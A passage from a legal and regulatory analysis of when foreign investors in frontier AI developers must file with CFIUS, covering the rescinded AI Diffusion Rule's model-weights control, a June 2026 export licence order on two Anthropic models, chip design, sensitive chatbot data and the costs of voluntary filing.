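On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it would rescind them by regulation and issue a replacement later. According to Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Morrison Foerster reported that industry and several US partners had protested against it. BIS (2025) had received 67 public comments by mid-May.

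The promised rescission took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. According to the government's regulatory agenda, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the agenda did not specify whether these included the entry for weights.

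Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress before the rules can take effect. In its 12 May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO distinguished between the two things Commerce had announced.

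Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only started to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO accepted this, and noted that one version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission while another said it had "initiated" one. Because Commerce had not completed the steps for changing a regulation, the rule remained in the regulations and legally in effect.

GAO reached a different conclusion about the instruction not to enforce, finding that it was a rule Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce argued that the instruction, too, was preliminary and only told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO replied that the instruction was final, applied to everyone covered by the underlying rule and changed what companies had to do in practice. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not sent it to Congress.

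Pillsbury advised exporters of chips and covered weights to keep checking whether the rule applied to their transactions, because the rule was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. The firm recognised, though, that companies had reason to rely on the press release.

### Did investors have to file in the meantime?

The argument that export controls on model weights created a duty to file starts from the wording of the CFIUS regulations. ECCN 4E091 was on the Commerce Control List for a qualifying reason, so the weights it covered were a critical technology. GAO found that the rule requiring a licence to export them was legally in effect, and Commerce told GAO that the rule would remain in the regulations until it finished rescinding it. BIS promised not to punish unlicensed exports, but that promise does not change the text, and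 the Treasury, which can seek fines for missed CFIUS filings, made no such promise.

The CFIUS test also supports this reading, because the parties must ignore most licence exceptions when they apply it. A developer that can export its weights without penalty may therefore still have to file.

However, the test is whether a licence "would be required", and for most of this period BIS was telling companies to carry on as if none were. In explaining why the press release was a rule, GAO found that it effectively suspended the licensing requirements. If BIS had suspended them, even improperly, an investor could argue that the developer needed no licence. A licence exception is also different from a refusal to enforce, because an exception leaves the requirement in place and lets the exporter avoid it only by meeting set conditions.

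The Treasury's reason for adopting the test also weighs against a duty to file because of 4E091. The Treasury wanted to rely on the judgement of export control agencies, and by May 2025 BIS, the responsible agency, had plainly rejected the policy on which that duty would have rested.

On the text alone, the argument for a duty to file is stronger, at least from 15 May 2025. Exporters did not have to comply before that date, so it is harder to say that a developer would have needed a licence. But a fine for not filing would have been difficult to justify, because an investor could point to an official announcement that the licence requirement no longer mattered, and CFIUS had already sent only a letter to one late filer in a case where harm was unlikely.

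An investor would also have needed to know whether the entry covered the developer's weights. That depended on how many operations the developer had used in training, how much of its training data came from other models, and how good the best published model was when the parties signed. Most of this information could come only from the developer. If the weights were below the threshold, or an exclusion applied, the weights did not trigger a filing under either reading.

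Neither the Treasury nor CFIUS appears to have explained publicly how 4E091 affected mandatory filings. Pillsbury's advice on the GAO decision discusses covered weights, but it concerns exports and does not mention CFIUS. Some lawyers may have privately advised clients to file as a precaution, but CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone filed because of 4E091.

### The rule that removed 4E091

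*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, removed the entry. BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced" and that it was now formalising the rescission it had announced in May 2025. This wording is consistent with the view that the licence requirement had had no legal force for 18 months, but it is harder to reconcile with Commerce's statement to GAO in January that it had only begun the rescission process.

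BIS (2026) stated in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, therefore helped remove the only listing that had made model weights a critical technology. The rule's summary explains the policy in terms of chips and data centres and does not mention CFIUS.

Most of the new rule deals with a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a lawyer's article in the National Law Review, had pointed out in June 2025 that once BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, no US export control would restrict providing cloud computing, even for developing AI in China.

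The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure for chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. It counts linked data centres together so that operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work among several sites. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

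BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. Another change makes it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip from certain designers is not a restricted data centre chip.

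Morrison Foerster describes the rule as removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control on model weights, and several licence exceptions. BIS kept one exception, for companies that make or develop advanced computing products. It also kept the worldwide reach of a provision that applies American export law to certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Neither covers weights, and BIS did not replace the control on weights that it removed. A licence order that the government sent to Anthropic in June 2026 is a separate matter.

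BIS's long-standing position on remote use of software also remains largely in place. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the new rule narrows it considerably but does not overturn it. The new licence requirement applies to the chips in a data centre, so a developer still does not export its weights when it lets a foreign customer use a model hosted in the United States.

The November rule changes which investors might have to file when a developer designs its own advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's text required a licence to send the most advanced chip designs anywhere in the world, so on a literal reading, a fund from almost any country could trigger a filing. The November rule restored the earlier requirements, which covered groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms embargo concerns, and added the five new countries. It covers related technology as well as the chips. A Singaporean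 fund that takes a board seat at such a developer may therefore have to file, which it would not have had to do before 2025, while the chip designs would not normally require a French fund to file.

A developer whose only sensitive technology is its weights is now in the same position as in 2024. Nothing it makes counts as critical technology under the Commerce Control List, so its foreign investors do not have to file on that ground, even if training the weights took far more than 10²⁶ operations.

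The duty to file is less clear for deals that were under way when the entry disappeared. Suppose a French fund signed a binding agreement on 12 November 2026 to take an observer seat at a developer with covered weights, and planned to close on 18 December. CFIUS rules fix the status of the technology at signing, so the weights remain a critical technology for that deal. A filing would have been due by 18 November, the last full day on which the licence requirement was in the regulations. By the closing date the developer needed no licence, and the CFIUS regulations do not specify which of these dates the parties must use to decide whether a licence is required.

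## Did the June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models create a duty to file?

While ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations but not being enforced, the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models under export control by sending the company a letter. For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence to send Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Such a letter does not normally create a duty to file with CFIUS, but this one arguably did for investors who signed a deal with Anthropic in those 18 days, because Commerce also invoked a power that CFIUS law mentions by name.

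### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. On 9 June it launched Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5, a version with cybersecurity safeguards, for the public. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, requiring a licence to export either model or release it to a foreign national, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own staff unless they were American citizens or permanent residents. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models.

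Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that a partner of the company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

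Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that on 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. Baran reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

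### How BIS can control an item by letter

Export licensing usually starts from the Commerce Control List, but Part 744 of the export regulations restricts exports according to who would receive an item or what they would do with it, even if the item is not on the list. Under several of these provisions, BIS can notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence.

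The requirement applies immediately, without public comment, and BIS does not normally publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

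Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This is the codified form of section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act.

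Both grounds for the order were open to challenge. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to the advice BIS had given for years. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

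The dispute about remote use matters little for CFIUS, because the filing test concerns sending the weights themselves to an investor. Rozenshtein doubted that remote use is an export but thought the weights were the clearest fit for export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which is more sceptical of the order, accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

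### Did Anthropic need a licence for every foreign investor?

The licence requirement is the easier to satisfy of the two conditions that the letter might have met. The definition of a US regulatory authorization in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.254* (2020) does not distinguish between a Commerce licence that the control list requires and one that a letter requires.

An ordinary control under section 744.22 would rarely affect a private investor such as a French pension fund, because the section concerns military intelligence. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, so between 12 and 30 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to send its models to any foreign fund. The partial relief of 26 June made almost no difference to these funds, because Anthropic still needed a licence to provide Fable 5 to anyone other than its American users.

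### Were the models a critical technology?

The eCFR limits the filing duty to "critical technologies for which a U.S. regulatory authorization would be required", so a licence requirement alone does not create one. This is the best argument that the June letter changed nothing for investors. BIS did not add an entry to the Commerce Control List or assign the models any of the reasons for control that the CFIUS definition requires of listed items. If Lutnick had cited only section 744.22(b), and no existing entry covered the models, Anthropic would have needed a licence to send them to any foreigner, but they would not have been critical technologies.

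However, ECCN 4E091 was already on the control list in June 2026. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both wrote as if the government had already rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the entry, but it was still in place. Lutnick's order named the two models without citing a control list number, so it isn't evidence that they crossed the entry's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Their ability isn't evidence of that either, since better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation.

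If the entry did cover Anthropic's weights, the case for a duty to file was much stronger in those 18 days than before. The listing would have made the weights a critical technology, and the letter imposed the licence requirement. The CFIUS regulations don't require both to come from the same rule. BIS had promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but in the June letter Commerce threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

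The second argument for a duty rests on the last part of the CFIUS definition, which in the eCFR covers "emerging and foundational technologies controlled under section 1758". That part mentions no list or reason for control, so the argument does not depend on the control list. Lutnick invoked section 1758 and imposed a control, and the statute's examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies*, BIS had earlier taken the position that technologies identified under section 1758 are critical technologies for CFIUS whether or not anyone labels them "emerging" or "foundational".

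The weak point in this argument is the word "identified". The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* sets out how the government must identify these technologies. The President leads a process that includes Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They must consider the technology's development abroad and how a control would affect its development in the United States, and the public must be able to comment. Six days after the letter, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it.

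Kessler's testimony the next month suggests that Commerce had not identified a technology in the way section 1758 requires. He told the committee that there had been no interagency review and none was needed, because letters of this kind do not go through the same process as licence applications. His answer concerned letters in general, and it leaves open whether Commerce could use section 1758 without that identification. If it could not, an investor could argue that the models were never "controlled under section 1758", whatever authority Lutnick cited. It also looks odd to call two products of one company an emerging technology while leaving other developers' models uncontrolled.

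The argument for a duty to file is still somewhat better on the wording. The CFIUS definition depends on whether the government controls a technology under section 1758, and Commerce announced that it was doing so. Nothing in the definition calls for investors to check whether Commerce followed the right procedure, and a fund that did not file would have been betting that the order was defective. The Treasury's wish to rely on the export control agencies' judgement counted against a duty under 4E091, but it supports one here because Commerce had judged these models too dangerous to send to any foreigner.

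Section 1758 excludes technologies that are already critical for another reason, such as a qualifying entry on the control list. If 4E091 covered the weights, the argument from section 1758 would fail, but the models would still be a critical technology. A fund that wanted to show otherwise would therefore have had to show both that 4E091 did not cover them and that Commerce had misused section 1758.

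Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that CFIUS reported two formal findings of failure to make a mandatory filing in 2025, but no penalties that year. CFIUS would probably not have treated a fund more harshly for wrongly concluding that it had no duty to file, since lawyers could reasonably disagree on that question.

### Which investors would have had to file?

Even if the order created a duty to file, it could have affected few deals. The parties assess whether something is a critical technology as of the date they sign, so a control that Commerce imposed under section 1758 on 12 June could not create a duty for a deal signed on 11 June, even if the deal closed in July. The duty would also not have applied to a deal signed on 1 July, unless 4E091 covered the weights.

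Suppose a Japanese fund, not covered by any exception, signed a binding agreement on 15 June to take a board observer seat at Anthropic and planned to close on 20 July. The filing would have been due by 20 June, while Anthropic still needed a licence. If the fund had planned to close on 1 September, the filing deadline would have been 2 August, a month after Lutnick withdrew the controls. It is unclear from the regulations whether the parties would still have had to file in that case.

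Whichever argument is right, the duty to file applies only to new transactions and changes in rights, so foreign investors who already held their stakes had nothing to report. The government could bar a company's foreign engineers from its own models without requiring its foreign shareholders to file with CFIUS. The letter did restrict what Anthropic could give those investors, since a foreign board observer would have needed a licence to receive the weights.

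Such letters usually stay private, which can make it harder for investors to know whether they must file. Anthropic announced the order on the day it arrived, but the legal grounds became public only when Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. If the letter had stayed private, a fund negotiating with Anthropic could have learned only from the company that Commerce had cited section 1758, and the fund's duty to file might have depended on that citation.

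### What officials and lawyers have said

No official or practitioner appears to have said publicly whether the June order affected CFIUS filings. Mayer Brown analysed both of Lutnick's legal grounds without mentioning CFIUS, and none of the 12 questions from the House members concerned it. Lawyers did know that controls under section 1758 can lead to mandatory filings. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* and Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* had both explained this. Perhaps the order ended before any client needed an answer.

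The government may well use the same tool again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Because BIS removed 4E091 in November, a new letter citing only section 744.22(b) would stop a developer from sending its model to any foreigner but would not require its new foreign investors to file. If BIS wanted them to file, it could place models in 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items without a permanent entry yet, as Mayer Brown suggested for other reasons. BIS used that category in 2020 to control satellite-image software for a reason that counts under CFIUS law.

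The government can also restrict a model without using export law. On 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the government, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step that the government had requested. Such a request imposes no licence requirement, so it could not meet the CFIUS test, however dangerous officials thought the model was.

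## What else could oblige a frontier developer's investors to file?

An investor in a frontier developer may have to file for reasons unrelated to model weights. A foreign government may own a large enough share of the investor, or the developer may make something else on a control list, such as a chip.

### Investors that a foreign government owns

eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets two thresholds for the government ground, and both must be met. The investor must acquire at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business, and the national and regional governments of a single foreign state must together hold at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. A fund that a government owns outright therefore need not file on this ground if it acquires 24 percent of the votes.

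Almost no investor can afford 25 percent of a very large company. Suppose a developer is worth $800 billion, each share carries one vote, and a sovereign wealth fund buys $10 billion of shares. The fund gets 1.25 percent of the votes and would have to spend $200 billion to reach the 25 percent threshold. Because the threshold is a percentage with no dollar limit, the amount a government can invest without reporting it rises with the developer's value.

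The 49 percent must also come from one country. If the Emirati and Saudi governments each owned 30 percent of a fund, neither would have a substantial interest, even though together they would own most of it. The governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom don't count.

When a government owns a buyer through a chain of companies, its share can count as more than the product of the holdings, because the parties treat a parent as owning all of its subsidiary. In the regulation's example, a government owns 75 percent of one company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which buys 30 percent of an American business. The government's share of the buyer counts as 75 percent. If the first company held only 49 percent of the second, it would not be the parent, and the parties would multiply the two holdings to get 36.75 percent, which is too low to require a filing.

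Governments that invest through private funds rarely meet the substantial-interest test, because limited partners' shares don't count when a general partner directs the fund. A sovereign fund could supply 90 percent of the money as a limited partner and still have no substantial interest.

A government is more likely to reach 25 percent in a smaller company connected with the developer. If a sovereign fund put $10 billion into a new $30 billion American company that owned data centres for an AI developer, and voting rights were proportional to investment, the fund would hold a third of the votes. Assuming CFIUS had the power to review the deal, the parties would have to file if the new company was itself a TID US business, which might depend on whose data its servers held.

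### Chips that a developer designs

OpenAI is the clearest example of a frontier developer that may make a critical technology besides its models. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it would design its own AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, and develop and deploy them with the chip company Broadcom. The companies plan to install enough of them by the end of 2029 to use 10 gigawatts of power. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, which it built for running language models and took from design to production in nine months.

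Jalapeño's export classification doesn't appear to be public. BIS lists advanced data centre chips for regional stability reasons, so they are a critical technology. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Jalapeño is more efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell and has higher throughput. Blackwell data centre chips are on the list, so Jalapeño very probably belongs there too.

Broadcom's role makes little difference, since the test covers any company that "designs" or "develops" the item. OpenAI has said publicly that the design is its own, whereas a developer that had only told a chipmaker how fast a chip should be could argue that it designed nothing.

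If the chip is listed, whether the parties must file depends largely on the investor's country. The country groups that Morrison Foerster lists for the November rule have long included Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A Saudi fund that took an observer seat at OpenAI today would therefore probably have to file, even with a 1 percent stake, while a French fund normally would not.

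Under the November rule, the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to BIS. Each addition could extend the filing requirement to new investors in AI companies that design chips, without any decision by CFIUS.

### Why buying or renting chips is different

Most developers train their models on chips that another company designed. Buying listed chips does not make a developer a critical technology business, no matter how many it owns. A developer that rents computing time is even further from meeting the test, because it never has the chips.

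The word "tests" leaves some room for doubt. The regulation's example, which FindLaw reproduces, excludes a company that only checks the fit and form of a component it buys, and a developer that installs finished chips in its servers is in much the same position. But if a chipmaker sent prototypes to the developer, and the developer's engineers measured the chips' performance and reported design faults, the example would not cover that work, and a cautious lawyer might treat it as testing.

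### Encryption, hacking tools and defence work

Almost every AI developer's software uses encryption, which BIS controls partly for national security reasons, but the encryption exception usually removes the duty to file. Many mass-market products stop being a critical technology once the developer completes the required steps, because they move to an entry that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Developers whose apps people download abroad need to work out how these export rules apply to them anyway.

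Encryption that stays under the stricter entry remains a critical technology even if the exception applies. The company is therefore a TID US business, and CFIUS can review a foreign investor's observer seat there. The exception removes only the duty to file that the encryption would create. Under the eCFR text, each critical technology and each relevant investor or shareholder must qualify for one of the three exceptions, so a developer with exempt encryption and a listed chip may still have to file because of the chip.

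Hacking tools could also trigger a mandatory filing. Since 2022, BIS has controlled, for national security reasons, products specially designed to create, deliver or command "intrusion software", meaning code that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. BIS also created a licence exception for much ordinary cybersecurity trade, but it is not one of the three that can exempt an investment from mandatory CFIUS filing. A company might therefore be free to send such a tool to a customer in a given country but still have to report an investor from there.

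A general-purpose model that can also write attack code probably doesn't meet this definition, because its developer did not specially design it for that purpose. The argument is weaker for a version the developer has trained to break into systems, or for unpublished software it has built around a model to deliver attacks. Anthropic's Mythos models are the obvious test case, given why the government restricted them in June 2026. However, the Commerce Department's order did not cite a control list entry, although citing one would have been simpler if officials had thought the intrusion entries covered the models. No agency appears to have publicly classified such a model.

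Defence work can oblige more investors to file, because a company needs State Department approval to send most items on the Munitions List to almost any country. None of the exemptions in the department's rules is among the three exceptions that count for CFIUS. If a company has even one product on the list, nearly every foreign investor who takes a board seat could therefore have to file, apart from the excepted investors.

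Selling to the military does not by itself oblige a developer's investors to file. The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, but a company that sells the armed forces the same chatbot it sells to banks has not made a weapon. A filing is more likely to be required if the company develops targeting software for a particular missile, or unpublished technical data about one. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of work a developer does, since the details are often secret.

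Nuclear work is similar but probably rarer. A developer that creates unpublished reactor technology could need Energy Department authorization to share it with an investor. If it only runs a model on a reactor company's own designs, the developer has probably not produced any nuclear technology.

### Developers inside larger companies

A developer's parent company may make controlled goods even if the developer does not. In February 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX makes space launch rockets, which are on the Munitions List, so it produces critical technology whether or not Grok counts as such. A foreign investor that wants a board or observer seat at SpaceX must normally file, even if it is interested only in the AI business.

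The answer may differ for an investor who buys into the subsidiary. The regulations that CustomsMobile reprints define a US business as an "entity". If a foreign fund bought shares in xAI itself, with rights only in xAI, whether it had to file would probably depend on what xAI and its own subsidiaries make, and SpaceX's rockets would not obviously count. CFIUS could still examine whether the parties had chosen this structure to evade review, and an arrangement made for that purpose can itself require a filing.

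A merger could also oblige existing shareholders to file. Suppose a rocket company bought a stand-alone AI laboratory where a foreign fund had an observer seat, and the fund exchanged its laboratory shares for shares in the rocket company. If the fund also received an observer seat at the rocket company, it would have made a new covered investment in a maker of critical technology, and the parties would probably have had to file before closing. They would not have had to file if the fund had received only ordinary shares.

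Google is also part of a larger group, Alphabet, and has designed its own AI chips for about a decade. Few of Alphabet's foreign shareholders have reason to think about CFIUS, because buying shares on a stock exchange doesn't give them a board seat or technical information. Anthropic, by contrast, is a separate company that has trained its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A private foreign investor can take an observer seat at Anthropic without having to file, unless the company makes some other listed item or a new order covers its models.

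### Do chatbot conversations count as sensitive personal data?

Personal data can make a developer a TID US business, though it can't make an AI model a critical technology. The regulation lists ten categories of identifiable data, including data on health, financial distress and precise location, biometric data such as fingerprints and voice templates, and applications for security clearances. A company generally qualifies if it has held or collected data in these categories on more than a million people in the past year, and some of them are US citizens.

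One category covers private "email, messaging, or chat communications", but only if they pass between users of a service and a main purpose of that service is to help people communicate with each other. This fits a social network's private messages much better than questions typed to ChatGPT, which go to software rather than to another person. That matters for xAI because it bought the social network X in 2025.

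Conversations with a chatbot are more likely to count because of their content. Many users describe their illnesses, moods or debts, and the regulation covers data "relating to the physical, mental, or psychological health condition of an individual". OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If just over one in 800 of them had mentioned a health condition from an account that identified them, OpenAI would have passed the one-million-person threshold on health data alone. People in different categories also count together toward the threshold. In one of the regulation's examples, a company with financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 qualifies.

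The regulation's wording gives little support to a developer's objection that it never asked for this information. A company that is still planning to reach a million people qualifies only if the data is an integrated part of its main products, but this condition does not apply to a company that has already passed a million. Deleting the data quickly doesn't lower the count, which includes everyone whose data the company collected during the year.

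A developer can also qualify with far fewer users. The million-person threshold does not apply to a company that tailors its products to US agencies with national security responsibilities, if it holds data in one of the categories. No threshold applies to the results of identifiable genetic tests. Under a literal reading of the rule, a single American who uploads a DNA report to a chatbot could make its developer a TID US business, though CFIUS would have trouble defending that reading.

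The developer of a popular consumer chatbot therefore almost certainly qualifies as a business that handles sensitive personal data. A developer that serves only businesses may qualify too, since a contractor that stores patients' medical information for another company also counts. But a small, young laboratory with no public product may hold no sensitive data. If it also makes no critical technology and has no role in critical infrastructure, CFIUS can review a foreign investor's observer seat there only if the investor gains control, however advanced the laboratory's research is.

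### Data centres and other infrastructure

The infrastructure branch depends on a list in Appendix A to the regulations, which Wiggin and Dana (2020) called "a frustrating maze of cross-references". The list includes certain telecommunications networks, power systems, pipelines and ports. It covers data centres that share a site with a landing point for undersea cables, but it has no general entry for data centres, however large, so a developer's largest training site could fall outside it.

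Each entry also specifies what a company must do with the infrastructure to qualify as a TID US business. In the regulation's examples, a company that operates an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, qualifies, but one that only maintains the building does not. A developer would not qualify merely by renting space near critical infrastructure.

AI developers might come under this branch through cybersecurity. In another example, a company that runs the cyber defences of a large oil storage site is a TID US business, but the company that makes the off-the-shelf security software used there is not. An AI developer that licenses a standard security product resembles the software maker. If its AI agents run the site's defences day to day under a contract, it looks more like the company that runs the defences. This question will arise more often as agents do more of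 this work.

Data centre companies can also qualify through the data they hold. A company that stores chatbot conversations on its own servers for a developer may maintain sensitive personal data directly. A company that supplies only the building and electricity is less likely to do so. If a sovereign fund has a third of a data centre company, this difference could determine whether the parties must file.

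| Route | What triggers it | Power to review or duty to file? | Developers it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | A 25% voting stake in a TID US business, by an investor in which one foreign state holds 49% | Duty to file | In practice, small developers and subsidiaries |
| Chip design | The developer designs a listed chip and would need a licence to send it to the investor | Both, if the investor gets control or a listed right | Probably OpenAI; others that design advanced chips |
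| Encryption | The developer makes encryption that counts as critical technology | Power to review; a duty only if no exception applies | Many developers, but seldom with a duty |
| Hacking tools | The developer makes listed intrusion tools | Both, on the same conditions as chips | Developers with specialised cyber products |
| Defence or nuclear work | The developer makes a controlled military or nuclear item | Both, on the same conditions as chips | Developers that build such items |
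| Parent company | The investor gets control of, or a listed right in, a parent that makes controlled goods | Both, if the parent would need a licence | xAI, through SpaceX |
| Personal data | The developer holds enough sensitive data, including data on US citizens | Power to review; a duty only on the government ground | Developers of popular chatbots |
| Infrastructure | The developer performs a listed function for listed infrastructure | Power to review; a duty only on the government ground | Few, mainly those that run cyber defences |

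## Why would anyone file voluntarily, and what is known about foreign stakes in frontier developers?

A foreign fund that takes an observer seat at a large AI developer is usually within CFIUS's jurisdiction but has no duty to file. The parties submit a filing jointly, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). An investor who wants a safe harbour therefore needs the developer's cooperation.

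### What does a filing cost?

The fee is the smallest burden of filing. CFIUS charges nothing for a declaration. Its fee for a notice rises with the value of the deal, up to $300,000 for deals worth $750 million or more, or 0.03 percent of a $1 billion investment. Legal bills can easily exceed the fee, and the parties must also give the government a detailed account of who owns the investor and what the American company makes and sells.

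Delay can matter more. In 2025, CFIUS took about a week on average to accept a declaration. For notices, it took about five business days to comment on a draft and three more to accept the formal filing before the review could begin. Notices that went on to an investigation took a median of 91 days. These figures exclude lapses in government funding, which stopped the clock from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again in early 2026 for some notices filed at the end of the year, for more than 120 days in total.

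A developer with many willing investors has little reason to wait three months for one of them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering documents, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A company in that position can instead offer a foreign fund shares without a board seat.

A developer probably fears conditions most, because many of them bind the American company. CFIUS adopted conditions in connection with 25 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, and it cleared 15 deals after the parties signed agreements to contain the risk. The conditions that year included separate computer networks, a government-approved security officer or director, outside audits, and government consent before a company moved its data to a new location. The consent requirement would be far more awkward for a developer that runs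 its models in several cloud companies' data centres and constantly moves work among them than for a chip designer with one office.

Whether filing is worth the expense depends partly on the size of the deal, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a notice costs a fund $1 million in fees and legal work, and a forced sale would lose it 20 percent of a $1 billion stake, or $200 million. Filing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a forced sale by more than half a percentage point. On a $5 million stake, a 20 percent loss would be $1 million, so even a filing that cost only $150,000 would have to lower the chance by more than 15 percentage points.

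This calculation overstates the benefit of filing because it assumes that filing does no harm. A filing puts the deal in front of officials who might never have looked at it, and CFIUS asked the parties to only nine unreported deals to file in 2025. The benefit also depends on how much a forced sale would cost the investor. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in a funding round the following year. An investor who bought at the first valuation and had to sell at the second would have missed any later gains, and perhaps accepted a discount for selling quickly, but would still have made a large profit.

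### How the investor's country changes the choice

Investors' choice of form suggests what they expect from CFIUS. In 2025, Chinese investors filed 33 notices and 5 declarations, and investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 and 6. French investors filed 10 notices and 14 declarations. Since declarations suit simple deals, the Chinese and Emirati investors seem to have expected questions. However, refiling inflates China's notice count in particular. China had the most notices of any country, but Japan, the Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals.

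Voluntary filing is probably most useful to investors that CFIUS would want to question but would probably clear in the end, a description that fits Gulf sovereign funds fairly well. A Dutch pension fund can expect clearance, but CFIUS is also unlikely to investigate it later if it doesn't file, so it gains little from the safe harbour. A Chinese state fund that wanted a seat at a frontier developer would expect a refusal, and filing would only bring that forward.

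### Why giving up rights is often cheaper

An investor can often avoid needing a safe harbour by taking a small stake with none of the rights that would make it a covered investment. Lawyers can write this into the contract in a few paragraphs, in which the investor promises not to seek those rights and the developer promises not to grant them.

The parties can also close in two steps. The fund first pays and takes passive shares, so the developer gets its money on time. The fund receives its observer seat later, only if CFIUS approves the seat. If CFIUS does not, the fund still keeps its shares.

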